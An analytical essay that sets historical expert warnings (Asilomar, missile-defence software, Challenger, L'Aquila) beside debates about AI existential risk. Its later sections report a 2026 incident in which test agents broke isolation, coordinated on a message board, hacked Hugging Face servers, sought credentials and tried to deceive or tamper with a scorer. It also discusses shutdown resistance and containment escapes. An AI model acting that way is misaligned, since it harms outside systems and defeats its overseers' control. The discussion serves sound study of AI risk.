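In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the combination, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine other American scientists, some of whom had helped invent the methods, published a letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. It asked researchers to postpone two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the dangers. One type would have given bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have combined DNA from animal viruses with DNA that copies itself in bacteria. No law required laboratories to comply but, as far as anyone knows, they did.

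The public relied on these scientists almost completely, because hardly anyone else knew that the experiments were possible. But a layperson could notice that the scientists giving the warning wanted to do the experiments themselves. That would have counted in their favour under Goldman's advice to look for signs of bias.

In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. According to the conference's summary statement, they agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. They described four levels of containment, ranging from laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking at work to laboratories behind air locks, where researchers showered on the way out. They also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside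 the laboratory, and to test this weakness rigorously before relying on it. They deferred some experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

The participants based these levels partly on a proposed mechanism and partly on guesswork. For example, they thought that DNA from warm-blooded animals was more likely than frog DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so it needed stricter containment. Other specialists could investigate that claim. But the participants admitted that estimates of risk would be "intuitive at first", and that nobody knew whether bacteria carrying pieces of animal DNA could infect animals. They therefore started with strict rules, listed the missing research and expected to revise the rules as results came in.

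The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that followed this model in 1976. Researchers then put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into weakened bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

James Watson signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it. The fears turned out to be exaggerated, but nobody knew this in 1974, so the pause wasn't necessarily a mistake. It lasted about seven months. If the scientists had been wrong to resume, laboratory workers would probably have fallen ill first, and then the public. Excessive caution delayed researchers' work and perhaps made patients wait longer for new drugs.

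A more serious criticism is that the scientists decided which questions the meeting would consider. The organisers limited it to accidental hazards, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. How to contain an experiment is largely a technical question, but whether anyone should do it is not. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it.

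In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to review it. The panel questioned scientists on both sides for several months and recommended letting the work continue with some extra safeguards. So laypeople could reach a sensible decision about the research, though they needed far more time than most citizens have.

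### Missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was to use sensors and weapons in space and on the ground to destroy missiles in flight. Software would have to detect an attack, distinguish warheads from decoys and direct the weapons, all within minutes.

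In 1985 the Pentagon invited David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on Navy aircraft, to join a panel on the computing problems of missile defence. The panel paid $1,000 a day, Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI*. He resigned in June, after about two months, and submitted eight essays explaining why the software would not be trustworthy. Parnas (1985) wrote in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that he did not object to weapons in general and that his reasons were technical.

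He began with the difference between software and most other engineering. A bridge bends slightly more under a slightly heavier load, so engineers can test a few loads and calculate the rest. In a program, a tiny change in the input can completely change the result, and there are far too many possible states to test them all. A program with only 300 yes-or-no settings has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In practice, programs become reliable because people use them, find errors and correct them.

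Parnas argued that SDI would not allow this:

1. The programmers would not know the requirements. Software that aims weapons depends on assumptions about the targets, but the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of the battle.
2. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions. Even small changes to aircraft software need flight tests, and some errors still appear only in combat.
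3. Nobody could repair it in use. The Navy sometimes flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to correct software, but a nuclear war might be over in about an hour.

He also doubted that a mathematical proof could replace testing. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but nobody could write a specification for SDI and know that it was right. The proofs he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines. He expected little help from AI either, because the rule-based programs of the time failed unpredictably.

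Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded", though he did not predict that the system would fail. Parnas (1986) explained in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that a country that did not trust its shield could not give up the threat of nuclear retaliation. The shield would therefore not achieve Reagan's goal, even if it would have worked.

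The panel he had left published its report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), in December. It concluded that the software would be feasible within several years if engineers designed the whole system around it. The panel criticised contractors who had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated software as a cheap addition. It preferred a decentralised system in which small groups of satellites acted mostly on their own. Closer coordination would prevent two groups from shooting at the same missile, but the panel found that it improved performance by only about 20 per cent. Without that coordination, engineers could test a small part of the system and infer how the rest would perform.

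The panel conceded that nobody could carry out a full-scale test short of war, but pointed out that this was also true of America's own nuclear missiles. If one type of missile had hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners could assume that about 80 per cent of them would hit their targets in a war, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's.

This reply deals with the problem of size better than with the problem of an unpredictable enemy. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of satellites, each with an 80 per cent chance of working. If they fail independently, between 750 and 850 will almost certainly work. But if they all run the same software, and the enemy has a decoy that defeats it, all 1,000 may fail together. Tests of one group would not reveal this unless the testers had thought of the same decoy.

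The two sides also had different goals in mind. The panel wanted mainly to make Soviet planners doubt that an attack would succeed, and did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect. A shield that stopped 80 per cent of 5,000 warheads might create that doubt, but it would still let 1,000 through. Parnas could therefore be right that the software would never justify abandoning deterrence, even if the panel was right that it was worth developing.

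Each side also questioned the other's motives. Parnas wrote that all the panel's members stood to profit if the programme continued, and that none had built real battle-management software. A draft *Statement on SDI* (1985), apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, accused the critics of "wishful thinking" for being too ready to believe that computer science supported views they held for other reasons. It suggested finding out how many failures and delays in earlier projects software had caused, and gave an impression, based on newspapers, that hardware had caused most of them. The question was a good one, but a spacecraft's software may fail rarely because engineers can test it realistically, which Parnas said SDI's engineers could not do.

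Parnas thought he had a duty to speak out as well as to resign. He told The New York Times (1985) that scientists and engineers should tell the president and the public that they had no "technological magic" for the task. Some colleagues had told him privately that the software was impossible but that the programme would pay for good research. He asked whether this was honest, since the public was paying for a defence. Teaching notes from Stanford University summarise what seem to be his guidelines, one of which is to solve a real problem rather than just please one's superiors.

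At first, taxpayers paid for any mistake. If the country had come to rely on the shield, a mistake would have endangered everyone under it. The government narrowed the programme's aims over the following years and ended it in its original form in 1993. Nobody built the system, so there was no experience to show who was right.

### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the launch planned for the next morning. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints between the sections of each rocket. The forecast was for temperatures below freezing, and no shuttle had flown with its O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C).

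In a teleconference with NASA, the engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least that warm. They argued that cold rubber is harder and takes longer to seal a gap. On the coldest previous flight, a year earlier, hot gas had blown past some of the O-rings. Roger Boisjoly had inspected the damage himself, and in *Telecon Meeting* he recalled that the memory drove him to argue against the launch.

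NASA's managers were not convinced. They later said the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. When they asked for a reassessment, Thiokol left the call to discuss it privately. Its liaison at the launch site, Allan McDonald, told the presidential inquiry that the company came back about half an hour later, said the evidence on temperature was inconclusive and recommended a launch. The engineers still disagreed. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

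Inconclusive evidence is a reason to launch only if those who want to wait have the burden of proof. Normally the contractor had to show that its rockets were ready to fly. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, testified that this time he felt he had to prove they were not. Boisjoly could say, correctly, that low temperatures were "away from goodness", but he could not say how likely a failure was.

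The data could have helped him more than they did. An important chart in the discussion showed only the seven earlier flights on which hot gas had damaged O-rings in these joints. The coldest of these flights had the most damage, but one of the warmest, at 75°F (24°C), came second, so the chart showed no clear effect of temperature. In an explanation that Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley say that people had left out the flights without damage because they thought these flights revealed nothing about temperature.

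There were 16 such flights, all at 66°F (19°C) or above. With them included, all four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be

(7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20) ≈ 0.004,

or about 1 in 250. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because someone who has already seen the chart can choose the dividing line that makes the pattern clearest. But it is much better evidence than the seven points alone.

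In their 1989 paper, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the data from all 23 flights to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure of these joints. They put it at 13 per cent or more at 31°F (−1°C) and around 2 per cent at 60°F (16°C). On these figures, waiting for warmer weather would have reduced the risk by about 11 percentage points, or 0.77 expected deaths for a crew of seven. The 31°F estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates to 22°F below the coldest earlier flight, but deciding on a short delay didn't require an exact figure.

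The public and the crew relied on a formal chain of reviews, in which each level certified to the next that the shuttle was ready. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that the paperwork for these reviews, several inches thick, did not mention the O-ring problem. Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, testified that he had decided not to pass the engineers' concerns up the chain, so the officials who gave final approval did not know of them. The crew did not know of them either. Under codes of ethics, an overruled engineer should notify another authority, but Thiokol's engineers had only about twelve hours to do so.

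The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found the same split between engineers and managers in their estimates of the overall risk. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The Rogers Commission blamed poor communication and managers who had minimised a known problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that over several years engineers and managers had together come to accept damage that the original design did not allow for, and that each flight that returned safely made the next one seem more acceptable. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and argued that managers had not knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.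 Much of the history in the commission's report fits her account. Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight on the shuttle's second mission, in 1981, and as more cases followed, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

Vaughan argues that NASA's usual insistence on data weakened the engineers' case, since they had approved earlier flights despite damage and could not give a probability when they objected to this one. If she is right, replacing a few managers would not have prevented another accident.

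NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joint. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* notes that the agency also adopted quantitative risk assessment, though late. In *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, Boisjoly complained that neither organisation had rethought its approach enough. In 2003 insulating foam broke off during a launch and damaged the shuttle *Columbia*, which disintegrated on its return. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and investigators again found that NASA had come to accept a recurring problem.

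### L'Aquila

Small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months in early 2009, and a local technician alarmed people by predicting a large one from measurements of radon gas. On 31 March the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, Guido Bertolaso, brought experts to the city. In a telephone call that investigators recorded, he described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public.

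Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior official in the department, gave a television interview. He said the scientific community had told him there was no danger, because the small shocks were releasing energy. He agreed when the interviewer suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine.

The public thus relied on an official's account of what scientists thought, and the technical reason he gave was wrong. Each one-point increase in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. It would take about 32,000 shocks of magnitude 3.3 to match the energy of one of magnitude 6.3, so a few hundred small ones make almost no difference. According to the minutes, one of the seismologists, Enzo Boschi, told the meeting that a large earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out.

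On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Two shocks had woken or worried people a few hours earlier. Many families in the area traditionally went outside after a tremor, but some survivors said their relatives had stayed indoors because of the authorities' statements.

In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Scientists around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. But the judge, Marco Billi, wrote that he had not convicted anyone for failing to predict one. He held that the experts had assessed the risk superficially and helped give people false reassurance. As in the Californian parole officer case, it mattered legally whether the victims had heard and believed the reassurance.

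An appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended term of two years. It held, in essence, that the experts' assessment should be judged by the science of the time, that informing the public was the Civil Protection Department's job, and that people had acted on De Bernardinis's interview. Italy's highest court upheld this decision in 2015. The courts therefore distinguished between what scientists say to one another and what an official tells the public in their name.

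That is a reasonable limit on criminal liability, but experts can have a moral duty where the law does not punish them. A seismologist who learns that an official has told a frightened city that scientists see no danger should correct him. Thomas Jordan, who chaired an international commission on earthquake forecasting after the disaster, explained that a series of small shocks can multiply the chance of a large earthquake by a hundred or more and still leave it at about 1 per cent or lower. The experts could have told people this and let each family decide what to do. Evacuating the city for months would have been very expensive, but spending a night in the car after a strong tremor is a small inconvenience.

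The convictions may also have encouraged excessive caution. In January 2013, three months after the first verdict, a warning led thousands of people in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany to spend a night outdoors, and no large earthquake followed.

### What carries over to AI

The four fields differed in what people already knew about the danger and in who could act on a warning. AI has some, but not all, of their advantages.

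| Case | Agreed model of the danger | Data on failures | Who could act on a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Good for known microbes, weak for new combinations | None at first, but safe experiments were possible | Individual laboratories, then the agencies that funded them |
| Missile defence | Good for missiles, weak for the reliability of huge programs | Only from other software | The US government |
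| *Challenger* | Good for rubber seals, incomplete for the joint | 23 earlier flights | NASA |
| L'Aquila | Good for how earthquakes happen, but not for when | Long records of past earthquakes | The authorities and each household |
| Advanced AI | None for loss of control | Plenty from today's systems, none from a catastrophe | Many companies and governments |

The mistake with the O-ring chart is easy to repeat in AI. California's figure of at least 80 losses of control at OpenAI does not show which conditions make an escape likely. Investigators would also need to know how many tests ended without an escape, and how those tests differed from the ones with escapes. If agents escaped in 60 of 1,000 tests with their safety filters off, and in 20 of 100,000 with the filters on, the filters would look very important. If the two test totals were swapped, the filters would seem to make escapes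 more likely.

Vaughan's account also applies to AI. If a laboratory's agents have tried to break out 20 times and a safeguard has stopped them every time, the laboratory's staff may come to see such attempts as normal. Mowshowitz's proposal to count every attempt as an incident would make it harder for them to see attempts that way.

Parnas's argument applies only partly to AI. A chatbot can become reliable through use and repair, as ordinary software does. The argument is much stronger for a future system that might hide its intentions during tests and then prevent people from correcting it, because nobody could test that situation realistically and people might never get the chance to repair the system. But Parnas showed only that people would lack good grounds for trusting the SDI software, so the same reasoning would count against relying on such an AI system without showing that it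 was likely to kill everyone.

Asilomar's rule of matching containment to risk resembles the if-then commitments that some AI companies have adopted. Its advice to test a barrier before relying on it also applies to AI sandboxes. But unlike bacteria, AI agents have looked for weaknesses in their containment. Biologists could also make their microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory, whereas companies want their agents to be as capable as possible. The pause of 1974 covered nearly everyone who could do the experiments, but when OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026, its competitors remained free to continue.

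The NIH relaxed its rules because experiments could show that the fears were exaggerated. No experiment could settle Krueger's question of whether an AI system would kill everyone, but researchers can study narrower questions, such as whether models resist being shut down when tested in a closed environment. Those who want strict rules for AI could say in advance which results would persuade them to relax the rules, as the biologists at Asilomar partly did.

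L'Aquila shows the risk of relying on spokespeople to report scientists' views. When a company's press office says that "our scientists" consider a model safe, the public cannot know whether the scientists said so, or whether they also said they could not rule out a disaster. The scientists can publish their own assessment, or at least correct a false account of it, though confidentiality agreements may make this difficult.

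An earthquake also happens regardless of what anyone says, but a warning about AI may lead a company to change its design or a government to stop a project. If no disaster follows, people may never learn whether the warning was right, just as nobody would have known for certain that Boisjoly was right if NASA had waited for a warmer day to launch Challenger.

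## Disputes about AI risk among AI researchers, and how much of each was technical

AI researchers have argued in public about existential risk for more than ten years, some of them against the same opponents for much of that time. Their claims fall into four kinds: technical premises about how AI systems work or would work, forecasts of what will happen or when, value judgements about how much risk to accept or which problem to deal with first, and appeals to authority. Sorting the claims this way separates the disagreements that research could settle from those it could not. It doesn't show who is right, because claims of any kind can be right or wrong.

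### 2016: a poll about superintelligence

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He was arguing against *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that far surpass people at almost every intellectual task. Etzioni had asked fellows of AAAI when they thought such machines would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows answered, a response rate of 41 per cent. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent thought it would never arrive.

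Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known researchers worried about AI as evidence that experts were not worried. Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the danger itself. More than half of those who replied put the chance of a bad or catastrophic outcome for humanity at 15 per cent or higher.

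Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's inference, since someone can expect a dam to fail in 40 years and still consider it a threat to the town below. But the 20 people who answered "never" do support him, because they can hardly fear a machine they think will never exist. Dafoe and Russell also read too much into the poll when they suggested the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, since the four answers apparently did not include "I don't know". Only 29 of the 100 researchers in Bostrom's poll had replied.

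The technical part of their reply was short. They said the danger came from "deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", which could be unpredictable and perhaps impossible to undo. They credited the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating the problem in 1960. This outlines a mechanism but does not explain why such a process would do harm.

The rest of the reply relied mostly on analogies and on the authority of eminent people, among them Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky. One analogy was to 1933, when Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story is a good reason not to trust an expert who calls something impossible, but it is not evidence that superintelligence is possible, because experts have also been right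 to dismiss many things.

In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also wrote that scientists should assess statements about AI risk with data, though all the data in this dispute were opinions.

### 2019: the machine that fetches coffee

In 2019 the dispute turned to how AI systems would behave. "Don't Fear the Terminator", a *Scientific American* article by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where he and Zador discussed it at length with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves the discussion.

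Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Russell illustrated it with a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose the machine gets 1 point for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else, and that a person will switch it off on the way with probability *p*. Its expected score is 1 − *p* if it simply carries on, and 1 if it first presses a button that disables the person, because it is then certain to deliver the coffee. A machine that maximises its expected score will therefore press the button whenever *p* is above zero, even if nobody has given it a fear of death or a desire for power.

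LeCun replied that the machine would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. That is correct for a single cup, but it doesn't apply to a goal with no end, such as another commenter's example of making as much money as possible on the stock market.

LeCun's main reply was that designers would add safeguards to the objective. He compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one. He was right that a simple extra term solves Russell's example. If the machine loses *K* points for disabling the person, it will press the button only if 1 − *K* is greater than 1 − *p*, meaning *K* is smaller than *p*. Since *p* can't exceed 1, a penalty of 2 points always prevents the attack.

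Russell worried that designers cannot list every harmful thing a capable machine might do. For example, a penalty for disabling people would not stop the coffee machine from locking them out of the kitchen. Zador unintentionally gave another example when he said that an all-powerful robot would not have to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch instead. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

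Zador's better objection was that attacking people is risky because they fight back. If *q* is the probability that trying to disable the person makes the machine fail, the machine should press the button only if *q* is smaller than *p*. A robot with a 1 per cent chance of being switched off and a 20 per cent chance of losing the struggle should leave the person alone. Russell's conclusion follows in his model because the button always works. How far it applies to the real world depends on how capable the machine is, since a more capable machine would be less likely to lose a struggle.

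The AI researcher Alex Turner later complained on his website, TurnTrout, that everyone in the thread had missed the right question. He argued that they should have asked how *probable* it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a system learns to seek it, given what people know about the machine's environment and its possible goals. Suppose, for example, that a machine can either let people switch it off or stay on and choose among nine other outcomes. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, staying on is best in 90 per cent of cases. Nobody gives machines random goals, and training does not produce perfect strategists, so this figure is not an estimate for any real system. But other specialists can check the calculation and dispute its assumptions, which they cannot do with a comparison to brakes.

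Russell's own remedy was to stop giving machines fixed goals. He wanted them to be uncertain about what people want, so that they would treat an attempt to switch them off as useful information. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues had worked out a simple version in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a robot gives its plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

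(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −10) = 2.

If the robot leaves its off switch alone and the owner stops only bad plans, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot has a reason to let the owner switch it off. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain its plan is good, and weakens if the owner often stops good plans by mistake.

LeCun also brought up a real system in the thread, saying that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that billions of people used. LeCun thought it was unremarkable, because the company had noticed the side effects and changed the objective. The example supports both positions, since it shows that builders do choose bad objectives and that they can correct them while they still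 control the system.

LeCun also suggested that if AI systems became clever enough to get around their objectives, people could build equally clever systems to set and enforce them. He likened these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one program produces fake pictures, for example, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio, a co-inventor of the method, answered that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed, the other program learns to produce whatever single output the judge rates highest. This exchange was one of the most technical in the discussion, and one of the few in which someone answered an analogy with experience of the system being compared.

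By the end, LeCun suggested that both sides agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective, and that people must therefore be able to change it. They still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with an unchangeable objective and enough power to threaten humanity. LeCun thought this risk was low, while Bengio worried that mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react as systems became more powerful.

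Bengio suspected that part of the disagreement was not technical. He wrote that perhaps LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not. If failure meant that everyone died, a 0.1 per cent chance of it would amount to about 8 million expected deaths. Whether that risk is acceptable, and in return for what, is a value judgement.

### 2023 and 2024: asking for a mechanism

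The one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023 started a new round of disputes. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning team, wrote soon afterwards that he did not understand how AI could cause human extinction, and asked to hear from people who could explain it. He found the arguments vague. He said he couldn't prove that AI would not wipe out humanity, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth would not lead aliens here to do so.

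Ng's failure to see a route to extinction is weak evidence that there isn't one, and a reader who was reassured by it was relying on his reputation. But it was fair to ask for a mechanism, since the statement gave none. After a conversation with Geoffrey Hinton, Ng reported that they agreed AI researchers need something like the rough consensus among climate scientists. They thought it would help to list the main technical questions, such as whether AI models understand the world.

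Later that year, Ng gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, a pretend command that would start a nuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon emissions and pointed out that humans were their main cause. However he phrased the request, the model never used the command. This is real evidence against the idea that a language model would pursue a badly worded goal regardless of what people obviously meant. It is much weaker evidence about a system that has learned to succeed at long tasks from thousands of scored attempts, because Ng's test gave GPT-4 no long task and no reward for using the command.

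Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan objected mainly to the statement's priorities. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they argued that the greatest risks from technology have usually come from the people who control it. They suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. If so, they reasoned, more urgent harms deserved more weight, and institutions dealing with those harms would also leave society better prepared for later ones. The claim about a missing advance is a forecast, and the conclusion about priorities is a value judgement that depends on it, so someone who shared their values but expected the advance within five years could reach the opposite conclusion.

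In 2019 Bengio had called it reasonable to think that people would manage to align AI with their values, but he had since become much more worried. In *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023) he described a more specific mechanism than the one in Russell's coffee machine example. A sufficiently capable system trained by reinforcement learning might find that the surest way to a high score is to take control of whatever computes it. People would want to undo this, so the system would then have a reason to stop them.

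The following year, in *Reasoning through Arguments against Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Bengio went through the objections one by one. His replies were of quite different kinds:

- To people who thought human-level AI was decades away, he answered that recent progress had been fast and that laws and treaties take years to prepare. This combined a forecast with a point about politics.
- To people who expected companies to build only well-behaved systems, he answered that nobody yet knew how to guarantee good behaviour in a very capable AI, and that competition encourages companies to cut corners. The first half is a technical premise, and a critic could refute it by demonstrating such a method.
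- To people who feared that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, he answered that society can work on both. This is mostly a value judgement.
- To people who compared the worry to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else, he answered that the chance was not tiny and cited surveys of AI researchers.

The last answer returned the dispute to where it was in 2016. If the probabilities in the surveys are guesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, they can't show that the risk is large enough to make the comparison with Pascal's wager wrong.

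### July 2026: evidence from real agents

Until 2026, nearly everyone in these exchanges argued from models, analogies or small tests. The attack on Hugging Face gave them thousands of pages of records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

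OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets could not be exploited in the permitted way. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of a model that OpenAI had released.

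According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and obtained some private data. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents had assumed that this scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the attack would not have earned them any points. Their written reasoning acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Early reports had treated the attack as an attempt to find the answers, and Fortune (2026) told readers in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

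These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They admitted they could not rule out that it had misled them. An agent's written reasoning also may not be what caused its behaviour.

One of LeCun's premises from 2019 no longer holds. He wrote then that the debate was premature because essentially no AI system was autonomous, and nobody had a good design for a machine that could devise new strategies in the real world to achieve its objective. The agents of July 2026 devised many such strategies without a person directing them.

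Russell's claim that dangerous behaviour needs no built-in drive for power looks stronger. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 66 expressed interest in gaining access or credentials that might be useful more generally, though an AI model classified the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and sought whatever access might help the group. This behaviour is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

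But the agents may not have reasoned that access would help them achieve a goal. OpenAI found that agents had cheated in similar ways increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded this. It also thought that the unauthorised communication began as an extension of training in which agents were meant to cooperate. An agent that has learned to look for ways around a test is dangerous too, but developers might be able to train the habit away. Turner's distinction between what is optimal and what a system learns therefore matters a great deal here.

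The evidence on self-preservation is mixed. Some agents accepted experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of success, to gather information for the others. A coffee machine that cared only about its own delivery would never do this. But several of these agents reasoned that their own attempt had probably failed already, so they had little to lose, and a group of agents can persist without any particular member. The seven questions that the investigators had agreed with OpenAI did not include whether agents would resist being switched off.

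The incident partly supports LeCun's comparison with brakes and partly counts against it. OpenAI had safeguards for its public products but did not apply them all to this test, partly because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, a team had noticed agents using a message board, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner. Competent people therefore left out some safeguards and did not correct a problem promptly.

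However, OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. It also says its existing monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. If these results hold up, simple safeguards work well on today's models, as LeCun said they would. The independent investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so for now OpenAI is the only source for these results.

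There was also some support for Bengio's point about judges that a system can exploit, and for the mechanism he described in 2023. Hundreds of agents tried to learn how to deceive or tamper with the program they thought would score them. They did not try to take permanent control of it, and the investigators found that the agents were trying to hide evidence from the scorer, not from people.

None of this shows how an AI system could cause human extinction. The agents failed to coordinate at times, some refused to join, and the attack ended within days. Ng could now name a way for developers to lose control of their agents, but he could still reasonably ask how that would lead to everyone's death. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan could point out that people had chosen to run the test with fewer safeguards. Their forecast that runaway AI would need an unforeseen scientific advance looks less likely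 to be right, though they had in mind much more than a loss of control lasting a few days.

### September 2026: the intelligence explosion paper

On 28 September, Hinton, Bengio and others published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). Its 22 authors warned that a loss of control could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction (정, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, 2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who signed in a personal capacity (InfoCom, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026).

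The mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced models today, and because a company can run many copies of a system at once, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Years of progress might then take months or less. The paper cites as evidence Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

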